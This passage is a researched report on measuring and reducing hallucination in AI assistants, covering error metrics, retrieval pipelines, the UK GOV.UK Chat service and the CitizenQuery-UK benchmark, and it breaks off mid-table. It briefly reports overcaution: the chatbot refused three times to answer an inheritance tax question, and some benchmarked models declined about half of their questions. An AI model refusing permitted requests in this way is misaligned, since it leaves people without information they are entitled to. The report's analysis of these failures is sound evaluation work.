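# Reducing hallucination in deployed AI assistants: evidence from public services and controlled experiments

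## What a hallucination is and how its rate is measured

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false or unsupported claims as fact. Researchers call this hallucination. In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy because its reference list cited works that do not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A redraft is due before cabinet by March 2027, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

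Public bodies also use this technology to answer citizens' questions about tax, benefits, health and law, and to summarise case files for officials. The model is the trained program that generates text, such as a version of GPT or Claude. The assistant is the product that an organisation builds around a model, with its own instructions, documents, filters and interface. The same model can be used in many assistants and make errors at a different rate in each.

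### Five answers to one question

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with the text the model was given.

An invented benefit can illustrate the related terms. Suppose that a government pays a Home Heating Grant of £300 a year to households with savings under £10,000. Care home residents cannot get it, and applications close on 31 January. All of this is on the official page. A citizen with £8,000 in savings asks an assistant whether she can get the grant, and it might answer in any of these ways.

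| Answer | What it is |
|---|---|
| Yes, unless you live in a care home. The savings limit is £10,000, and you must apply by 31 January. | Correct and grounded |
| No. The savings limit is £6,000. | Hallucination: the page gives a different limit |
| Yes. Send in form HG7 with the £15 processing fee. | Fabrication: there is no such form and no fee |
| Yes. Your savings are under the £10,000 limit. | Omission: the care home exception and the deadline are missing |
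| I can't confirm that. Please ring the grant helpline. | Abstention |

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a fee, a rule, an event or a citation. Fabrications often resemble real things. News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) exposed at least six made-up references among the 67 in South Africa's draft policy. One gave a volume, issue and page numbers in the *Journal of African Law*, a real journal, but that issue contains no such article.

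Omissions need to be counted separately, because an answer can mislead without saying anything false. The fourth answer would score perfectly on a count of false statements, but it would mislead a reader who lives in a care home. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Here it does no harm, but it wastes the citizen's time because the answer is on the page.

Groundedness is the degree to which the source documents support an answer's claims. It does not guarantee truth. If ministers cut the savings limit to £7,000 last week and nobody has updated the page, the first answer is now wrong even though it is fully grounded.

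Researchers define hallucination differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest allowed a hedged answer, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe...", to be counted together with a flat falsehood. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The distinction matters because a citizen is more likely to check a hedged answer than a confident one.

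### Why fluent text can be false

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. Software then adds one of the more likely tokens to the text, and the process repeats. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the training text.

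Nothing in that cycle looks up a fact. After the words "The savings limit is £", the figures 6,000 and 10,000 are equally grammatical. If the training text held many pages about other benefits with a £6,000 limit, and few or none about this grant, the model may well give the wrong figure the higher probability. The sentence then reads as smoothly as a true one. Later training makes models far more accurate than this description suggests, though OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards still give a lucky guess more credit than an admission of ignorance. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make such errors persuasive, but notes that this still needs testing.

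A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Kim and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by rewording the question without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after a trick question in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark although they know it was Noah. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels. The researchers also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The methods for reducing hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions, and confabulations were the hardest to correct even when the models were given outside information. Trying ten phrasings of a failed question therefore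 gives an operator some indication of whether a better prompt is likely to help.

Cossio also presents a proof that hallucination is inevitable. For any language model that a computer can run, one can construct a set of questions and correct answers on which the model will sometimes be wrong. The proof is sound, but it has little relevance to a benefits service. It counts every output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, including an honest "I don't know", and it does not estimate how often a model will err on the questions people actually ask.

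### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

The usual way to supply missing knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant finds relevant documents, then gives them to the model to answer from.

1. Splitting. Software cuts the documents, say every page of a benefits website, into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception.
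2. Turning text into vectors. A second model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Searching. The embedding model converts the citizen's question in the same way, and software looks for the stored vectors closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question vector q and a passage vector p is the cosine of the angle between them, q·p / (|q||p|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. Many systems run an ordinary keyword search alongside, because vectors can blur exact strings such as form numbers.
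4. Ranking. The first search is fast and rough. A slower model then compares the question with each candidate passage and puts the candidates in order, and the system keeps the best few.
5. Generating. The assistant places those passages in the prompt together with the question, usually with an instruction to answer only from them. The model then generates text exactly as before. The passages make the right words much more probable, but they do not rule out the wrong ones.
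6. Citing. The assistant attaches links to the passages. Either the model writes the references as part of its answer or separate software adds them. A link can lead to a real page that does not support the sentence beside it.

An error at any step carries through to the answer. If the search misses the page on the heating grant, the model has to decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training. The retrieved text may also be false. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers.

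In one experiment with the Japanese bar exam, adding example answers and the text of the laws to the prompt cut the hallucination rate by about a third. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned in its written answers. Without examples or legal texts in the prompt, 34.7% of the mentions were hallucinations. The rate fell to 30.8% with example answers and to 22.8% with both examples and the text of the laws.

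### Where an operator or a user can act

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts causes and remedies by stage: the training data, training, and inference, when the model generates an answer. A public body that rents a model from a large developer has no control over the original data and little over training, so most of what it can change is around inference.

The user controls only what she types, called the user prompt. She can give more detail or ask for a source. The operator writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see, and can use it to tell the model when to abstain. Either can add a few example questions and answers for the model to imitate, a technique called few-shot prompting. The operator also chooses the documents for retrieval and keeps them up to date, which may mean rewriting pages that cause search errors.

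Changing the model itself takes more resources. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. Switching to another model is often simpler, though the new one may respond differently to the same instructions. The last option is to have people or software check answers before or after they go out. An operator has a feedback loop when errors found in use lead to changes in the prompt, the documents or the model. To know whether any of these changes worked, the operator needs to compare the hallucination rate before and after, and there are several ways to calculate it.

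### Counting answers or counting claims

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) asks what developers have measured when they report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". That depends partly on whether the hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain an error or the share of individual claims that are wrong. The two rates can differ widely. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Long answers can therefore score badly on the first measure even when few of their claims are wrong.

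Real errors tend to cluster. Of the 4,000 Arabic answers in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), 1,789 contain hallucinations. Those answers contain 2,419 separate errors, and 78% of them have just one. The measured rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. With nearly nine claims per response, independent errors would have put at least one error in about 70% of responses, but the 22.0% figure excludes minor errors. Either 12.7% or 22.0% could be reported as the model's hallucination rate.

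The bar exam study used an even narrower unit, the single mention of a law or precedent. An answer that cited only real laws but reasoned badly from them would have had a hallucination rate of zero. Some measures also count omissions. The F1@K score, for example, rewards an answer for including more supported facts as well as for including fewer false ones.

### What abstention does to the figures

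*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes between wrong answers as a share of all questions and wrong answers as a share of questions answered. If Assistant A answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, both rates are 10%. If Assistant B abstains on 200 of the same questions and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong, the first rate is 4% and the second is 5%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use a third rate in *AA-Omniscience*, their benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions. They divide wrong answers by all questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions.

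| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 17% |

B is two, two and a half or six times better than A, depending on the row. None of the three rates reflects that B also gave 140 fewer right answers. Jackson and colleagues publish an index that combines right and wrong answers. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives no points for abstentions, and it is scaled so that the maximum is 100. A scores higher on this index, with 80 against 72.

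Whether A is better than B depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, A scores 900 − 100k and B scores 760 − 40k, so B is better once k exceeds about 2.3. For a question about a library's opening hours, k may be lower than that, but for one about an asylum deadline it is surely far higher. A service that handles both kinds of question therefore has reason to set a different abstention threshold for each.

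Published results show the same effect. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained more. Models can also abstain too much. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in that benchmark.

A hallucination rate can badly mislead a reader who overlooks its denominator. Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The model answered 39% of the questions correctly, and the 81% is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly. It was therefore wrong on about half of all the questions. The benchmark's makers also chose the questions for their difficulty and allowed no web search, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the same model would hallucinate in an assistant that answers routine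 questions from official pages.

### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed with people much more closely than ROUGE did. ROUGE is an older score based on word overlap, and it missed many hallucinations.

A judge's reliability depends heavily on the subject. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucinations in computer code, a judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses and found 93% of the hallucinations. The agreement figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers re-examined their own labels wherever the judge had disagreed. Still, the task is fairly clear, because a software package either exists or does not. Answers from a mental health chatbot were much harder to judge.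 In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), judges from the GPT family caught only 9.3% of hallucinations. If 20% of a chatbot's answers contained a hallucination, a judge with that detection rate would report a rate of about 2%, ignoring false alarms. A different model, o3, caught every omission in the same study, but fewer than one in five of its alarms was correct.

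Using several LLM judges helps to expose one that scores differently from the rest. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored a coaching assistant for dental hygiene students, and one raised hallucination flags that none of the other four supported. But judges that agree may all be making the same mistake, and the study had no expert labels to show which judges were right.

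Human labels need checking too. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed 141 cases from two established benchmarks in which at least one model's verdict conflicted with the original human label. They settled on "hallucination" in 83% of the cases from one benchmark and 73% from the other, and the models' measured accuracy rose when the researchers used the revised labels. The two reviewers disagreed with each other on 12% to 17% of the cases.

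## GOV.UK Chat: raising accuracy in a national information service

GOV.UK Chat is an AI assistant that answers questions about UK government services, including tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and officially launched the assistant in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the share of answers rated accurate rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026.

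The assistant uses RAG and an outside developer's model to answer from GOV.UK pages. GDS has not fine-tuned a model for the service. According to its case study *GOV.UK Chat*, retrieval gives more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning would because GOV.UK changes often. GDS has tried most of the other methods an operator can use to reduce hallucination.

### From prototype to public release

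The prototype retrieved whole web pages and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GDS tested it with colleagues and then a dozen users before inviting 1,000 people to a pilot in late 2023. Experts assessed a sample of the answers. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) gave no accuracy score but said the answers fell short of the standard GOV.UK needs.

GDS saw a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It did not explain why, but the cause may be retrieval. A vague question gives the search little to match, and an inappropriate one may have no official page that answers it. In both cases the model receives passages that do not contain the answer, and it may generate one anyway. Some other questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long for the model to process.

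Two larger pilots followed. In the first, from November 2024, GDS linked to the assistant from selected business pages of the website and let people in from a waiting list (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). The second, which Lloyd's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to October 2025, used a test version of the app. By then the assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record from GDS's parent department, DSIT. GDS released the assistant to all app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and published the first usage figures seven weeks later in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

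| Stage | Users | Questions asked | Model | Answers GDS reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited pilot, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not stated | GPT-3.5 Turbo | A sample, size not stated |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1,084 question-answer pairs |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Soft launch, March to May 2026 | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 | A Claude model | Not stated |

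### Giving the model better passages

Several of the changes in GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) concern the text that the model receives.

GDS first filters GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. It uses their metadata, such as document type, to favour current, authoritative guidance and to remove pages that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. According to DSIT, about 100,000 pages remained in October 2025. Filtering makes the assistant less likely to base an answer on an obsolete page, but it also narrows what the assistant can draw on. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, the assistant's sources do not include the manuals of the tax authority, HMRC, which hold much of the detail on unusual cases.

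Software then splits each page into sections and keeps the headings with each passage. The 100,000 pages became roughly 700,000 passages. Splitting deals with pages that were too long for the prototype, and the headings preserve context. On the invented Home Heating Grant page from the previous section, the sentence "You must apply by 31 January" could be about any benefit if read alone. If the passage carries the headings "Home Heating Grant" and "How to apply", the model is less likely to attach the deadline to a different scheme.

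GDS next changed the order of the search results. Searching by meaning copes well with different phrasings, but a current guide and an old announcement about the same benefit can both closely match a question. GDS reviewed every type of document on the site and gave each a weight, which the software considers alongside the closeness of the match. For example, if the old announcement scores 0.82 for closeness and the guide 0.80, and the software multiplies these scores by weights of 0.8 for announcements and 1 for guides, the guide comes first with 0.80 against 0.66.

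GDS also compared several embedding models and chose Amazon's Titan for its balance of quality and efficiency. It has tried adding keyword search and a second model that re-ranks the results, and is still working on retrieval.

### Routing and clarifying questions

Question routing addresses the kinds of query that led to hallucinations in 2023. Without it, the assistant might treat every message as a request for facts. A model identifies what the user wants and picks from a fixed set of ways to respond. It can return a greeting, explain that the assistant does not give advice and suggest an alternative, or pass on a genuine question to be answered from GOV.UK.

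During the web pilot, some users phrased questions in ways that the assistant could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. GDS then added clarifying questions, so the assistant can now ask what an ambiguous question means, which is safer than guessing. For example, someone who types "Can I get help with heating?" might mean a grant, a discount on a bill or a new boiler.

A government team had found similar problems when it reviewed 200 real question-answer pairs from a RAG system connected to GOV.UK. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, reports that the system could misread what people needed when it went straight to an answer. It also abstained when it should have answered. When one user asked for the State Pension age, the system replied that it had no specific information and offered a link. The team identified at least eight ways to improve such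 conversations, including asking clarifying questions first.

GDS reports that the assistant now answers 88% of questions that government guidance covers. GDS has not given an earlier rate, so the effect of clarifying questions on their own is unknown. These questions also help only when the model detects that something is missing.

Users can also reduce ambiguity. The assistant interprets each question in light of earlier messages, so a question about a pension may affect how it interprets a later one about childcare. GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* says that clearing the chat before changing subject will make the answers more accurate.

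### Instructions, formats and partial answers

The system prompt tells the model to base its answers only on GOV.UK guidance. DSIT says the assistant also tells the model to ignore its training data. A model cannot do that, because its ability to read and write comes from the same training. The instruction therefore makes claims from outside the guidance less likely but does not rule them out. GDS also used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, and goal-oriented prompting, which tells it what the answer should achieve.

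The model receives and returns text in JSON, a format that stores information in labelled fields. Each retrieved passage comes with a description of its page and the headings above it. The model must cite the passages it uses, which helps to prevent invented web addresses because software can look up a cited passage's stored address instead of relying on the model to write one.

When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the assistant answers that part and points to the most relevant guidance. In the heating grant example, if the page gave the savings limit but no deadline, the assistant would ideally state the limit and say that it could not find the deadline. The user would still get useful information, and allowing a partial answer should make the model less likely to invent a plausible date.

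GDS says that its changes to prompts and formats significantly improved accuracy and completeness. It does not say by how much.

### Checks before and after generation

In July 2024 GDS decided to add a check on finished answers, after testers who tried to break the system exposed problems that the team did not think better prompts could solve. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), a record of the decision, compares three designs. A separate model call for each rule would be transparent and flexible, but slow and expensive. Fine-tuning a model might be accurate, but it would need many training examples and repeated retraining. GDS chose to put all the rules into one call to GPT-4o, which had done well in tests and could be ready for the web pilot. It planned to watch for false positives, meaning acceptable answers that the check blocks.

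GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes the version in use in April 2026. Before generation, a model checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the assistant into inappropriate or harmful responses. Separate software rejects messages that contain common forms of personal data, such as card numbers. After generation, a model checks the answer against a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that the answer breaks. The published examples of forbidden content are personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric.

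Users made 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots, and GDS says all of them failed. This is good evidence about misuse but almost no evidence about hallucination. None of the published example rules involves checking an answer's claims against the retrieved passages, so an answer with the wrong savings limit could reach the user without breaking any rule. The full list of rules is private and may include such a check.

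### Accuracy and speed

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS attributes the delay mainly to its choice of model. It put accuracy first, and the newest models were more powerful but slower. It also tested open-source models and uses smaller models for some steps. Every extra check adds time, which is one reason GDS avoided a separate call for each rule in 2024.

GDS showed 144 people answers at four speeds and in three response modes. Users accepted the wait but were more satisfied when answers came faster. They also liked streaming, which displays the start of an answer while the model is still generating the rest. GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks before using streaming, because a check that reads the complete answer cannot block a sentence the user has already seen.

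Ten seconds is short compared with a helpline call. DSIT reports that the assistant was also faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, but only comparable to using the site's search.

### How GDS finds errors and tests changes

GDS judges each change against six criteria and wants it to improve at least one without making the others worse.

| Criterion | What GDS wants | Example of a failure |
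|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved text | A claim that no passage supports |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly | A needless abstention |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | A wrong threshold |
| Factual completeness | The answer has all the necessary details | A missing exception |
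| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | Conflicting answers to the same question |
| Reputational safety | The answer contains nothing inappropriate | A political opinion |

The first and third criteria both treat GOV.UK as correct, so an answer that repeats an out-of-date page can pass both.

Automated tests let the team try changes quickly. GDS's *govuk-chat-evaluation* tool runs stored questions through one part of the system and compares the output with the expected result. For the router, the expected result is the right category. For a finished answer, it is an ideal answer, and LLM judges score qualities such as factual precision and factual recall. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that it includes. If the ideal answer about the heating grant has three facts, and the assistant correctly gives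 only one of them, the savings limit, its precision is 100% and its recall is 33%.

An automated score can also miss hallucinations because of how it is designed. In December 2025 a developer on the project proposed a measure of faithfulness to the retrieved text, and the team adopted it the following month. In *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), one model call extracts facts from the sources, another extracts claims from the answer, and a third labels each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). Only a "no" lowers the score. If the assistant said that the heating grant had a £6,000 savings limit, the claim would lower the score because the page gives £10,000. If it invented a £15 fee that the page neither mentions nor rules out, the third call would probably label the claim "idk", and the score would not fall.

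The first version also had a bug. In a trial question about passports, the judge received no source text, labelled every claim "idk" and gave a perfect score. A colleague later found that the test command was supplying no sources, and showed how to fix it with a small change. The measure came after both pilots, and GDS has not said that it contributed to the 90% figure. But the bug supports one of GDS's lessons, that a team must look closely at outputs as well as metrics.

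People do the second kind of evaluation. HMRC specialists scored tax answers during development, and content designers wrote example answers for comparison. In the web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 question-answer pairs and 419 conversations. By reading whole conversations, reviewers can find problems that don't show in a single answer, such as a user having to ask the same question three times.

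The third is live monitoring, in which software flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. GDS then looks for a general cause instead of writing fixes for particular questions, because the assistant covers too many topics for that to work. If the heating grant answer lacked its deadline, the team might change how the software splits pages or how the prompt asks for conditions, then rerun the stored tests to see whether other answers got better or worse.

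### What 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate mean together

The two figures are easy to misread because they probably have different denominators. If the 90% applies only to questions that the assistant answered, then 100 in-scope questions lead to these results:

| Result | Questions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 79 |
| Inaccurate answer | 9 |
| No answer | 12 |

A user with an in-scope question would then have about a 79% chance of an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792).

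GDS does not state the denominator, but its wording supports this reading. It says that it assesses answers, and that assessors rate "an answer" as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. The reported accuracy is also higher than the 88% answer rate, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same sample and unanswered questions counted as inaccurate. GDS does not say whether the figures share a sample, but the review of 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot is the likely source of both.

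Many of the nine inaccurate answers are omissions rather than hallucinations in this report's terms, because GDS says the assistant often answered some parts of a question but not others. GDS has not published how many fall into each category, so the hallucination rate could be anywhere from very low to nearly 10% of answers. The strict standard also creates an odd incentive, because assessors may mark a partial answer as inaccurate even when it helps the user and raises the answer rate.

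### What caused the rise

Accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, so the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half, from 24% to 10%. GDS does not say how many answers the 76% came from, but if both scores came from samples of about a thousand, the increase is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error would be about two and a half points for the 76% and two points for the 90%, or somewhat more because some questions came from the same user.

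The cause of the gain is much harder to establish. GDS credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, but no published breakdown shows how much each contributed. Between the 2023 prototype and the app pilot, GDS switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then to Claude Sonnet 4, and also changed the retrieval, prompts and routing. The web pilot recruited people with business questions, while the app pilot was open to questions on any topic. If the later questions were easier, accuracy would have risen without any improvement in the assistant.

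GDS could separate some of these effects by running two tests on one fixed set of questions. The first would compare the old and new models with the same retrieval and prompts, and the second would compare the old and new retrieval with the same model. Its evaluation tool seems well suited to this. Without such results, another public body cannot tell whether it would gain more from copying the pipeline or from using a newer model.

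User satisfaction is not a reliable measure of accuracy, because many users cannot tell when an answer leaves out an exception they have never heard of. In the survey of 157 people after the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The figures for the app pilot were 73% and 64%, apparently from only 45 responses. The second survey is too small to show a modest change, but it gives no sign that satisfaction rose along with accuracy.

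GDS also says its assistant scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, which the Open Data Institute has tested separately.

### What users believed about errors

In the 2023 pilot, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three beliefs found in later research. Some users thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers from GOV.UK could not be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake themselves. The last belief is especially risky because people usually ask about rules they do not know.

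GDS first put a short warning on the start page and then tried a separate page before the chat, but neither worked well enough. It then moved the warnings into the chat as a series of messages, timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared. GDS used the messages to explain hallucination and to warn that the assistant might present wrong information confidently. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". GDS described the risk as common to all generative AI so that people would not think it was unique to this product.

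After the redesign, just under 80% of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than before, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because GDS had asked the question slightly differently in earlier tests. These participants saw a longer introduction, which GDS cut to three messages for the app release. The messages cover the assistant's purpose, the need to check answers and the use of conversation data.

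Every answer also has links under the heading "Check this answer". These began as a list of sources for the development team, and GDS kept them after seeing test users follow them for reassurance or more detail. They make errors easier to find, but only if the user opens the page and reads as far as the relevant condition.

### Errors after the launch

GDS said at the launch that performance matched the recent pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reported this as accuracy in line with the 90% benchmark. GDS gave no new sample size or score. If all of the first 15,000 questions had been in scope, the pilot's rates would imply about 1,300 inaccurate answers in seven weeks. The true number is probably lower, since some questions were surely out of scope. The number of inaccurate answers could grow a great deal, because the app already had 563,000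 registered users, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

The tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that GOV.UK Chat had given misleading answers on childcare and capital gains tax, according to Horton's *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026). *The model is not the service* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026), a commentary on the launch, describes the childcare case. Someone asked what would happen to their tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

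Parents lose the entitlement when their expected adjusted net income, a tax measure that can differ from salary, goes over £100,000. The conclusion could have been right for someone on exactly £100,000, but would have been wrong for someone on £100,001. The assistant left out the threshold and did not ask for the information it needed, although GDS had by then added clarifying questions. The question probably did not look ambiguous, because its wording was clear and only the user's circumstances were missing.

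The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, ran its own test in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a good answer on whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant hallucinated that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due, and the error could be expensive for anyone who believed it.

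Another answer was harder to classify. LITRG asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay a winter fuel payment, and the assistant began with "No". The charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a modest second income could change the result. The answer then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed this.

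LITRG judged accuracy to be below 90% in its test on a small sample of tax questions, but it gave no figure. This does not contradict GDS's result. If a third of questions were about tax and the assistant got 80% of those right, 95% accuracy on the rest would still give an average of 90%. Scores for each topic would be more useful than the average, especially as tax is among the subjects people ask about most.

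The consumer organisation Which? found that the assistant omitted information and was too cautious. When its writer asked about tax on rental income, the assistant correctly gave the £1,000 allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It did not mention that landlords must choose between the allowance and their actual expenses, or that new digital reporting rules had begun in April 2026 for those earning over £50,000. The assistant explained the digital rules in detail when the writer asked about them directly, so the guidance was available to it but the first answer had left it out.

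The same writer asked three times how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer. The stated reason for the third refusal was that the response might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. This may be the kind of false positive that GDS worried about in 2024, or the intended response to a request for advice. The distinction affects the published answer rate of 88%, because a refusal lowers it only if reviewers consider the question in scope.

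Ian Murray, then the minister responsible for digital government, told The Times before the launch that the assistant was "much more accurate than the human context", but none of the methods GDS lists for its two pilots involved scoring helpline staff on the same questions. Staff can also ask about a caller's circumstances or pass a difficult case to a specialist. GDS is working on a way to transfer users to departmental support, partly because some pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records.

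For now, users bear most of the cost of the assistant's mistakes. According to Which?, people who rely on a wrong answer must still pay the tax they owe and may face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on the advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks few users could overturn a penalty by pointing to the assistant's errors, because the assistant shows repeated warnings to check its answers.

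## CitizenQuery-UK: 11 models tested on questions about public services

Many people ask general assistants such as ChatGPT about tax and benefits. CitizenQuery-UK is a set of 22,066 questions and answers for testing what the models behind such assistants know about UK public services. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, and its collaborators released it in February 2026. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on part of the set. The models had no web search and received no GOV.UK pages, so the results show what they could recall from training.

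### Questions written by a model

The researchers collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The model Qwen 2.5 72B then wrote questions and expected answers from each page. It imitated the style of real questions from online forums, mainly Reddit, and gave each question an invented asker with an age, job, income and region.

This makes it easy to cover all 16 topics on GOV.UK's home page, but any mistake in an expected answer distorts the scores. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs, under 0.5% of the total. In one published example, someone under 18 asks for help to fund an employee's tax refund. The expected answer is that the money usually takes three weeks to arrive, but up to 10 days if the employer gives bank details. The benchmark counts this answer as correct, although it makes little sense.

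### From an answer to a score

Scoring has four steps.

1. Finding abstentions. A small classifier looks for answers that decline the question and removes them from the scoring.
2. Splitting. A model, Llama 3.1 8B, breaks the rest of the answers into single claims. It has already broken each expected answer into facts.
3. Checking. The same model compares each claim with the expected answer and marks it as supported only if the expected answer backs it up.
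4. Scoring. Software combines precision and recall into the F1@K score.

If the expected answer has K facts, and the model's answer has N claims of which S are supported, then:

- precision = S / N
- recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has 8 facts and the model makes 14 claims, 10 of them supported. Precision is 10/14, or 0.71. Recall would be 10/8, so the formula caps it at 1. F1@K is 2 × 0.71 × 1 / 1.71, or 0.83.

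One fact can support several claims, so an answer can have more supported claims than there are facts. The formula's weakness is that it counts supported claims regardless of which facts they cover. In the earlier example of the invented Home Heating Grant, all ten supported claims could be about the savings limit and the deadline. Recall would still be 1, even if the answer never mentioned that care home residents cannot get the grant.

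### Good typical answers and a poor worst quarter

The table gives the scores with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with three examples (few-shot). "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the expected answer.

| Model | Median score, zero-shot | Mean score, zero-shot | Mean score, few-shot | Extra claims, zero-shot | Extra claims, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
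| Kimi K2 | 0.857 | 0.745 | 0.799 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.923 | 0.829 | 0.860 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.938 | 0.787 | 0.800 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
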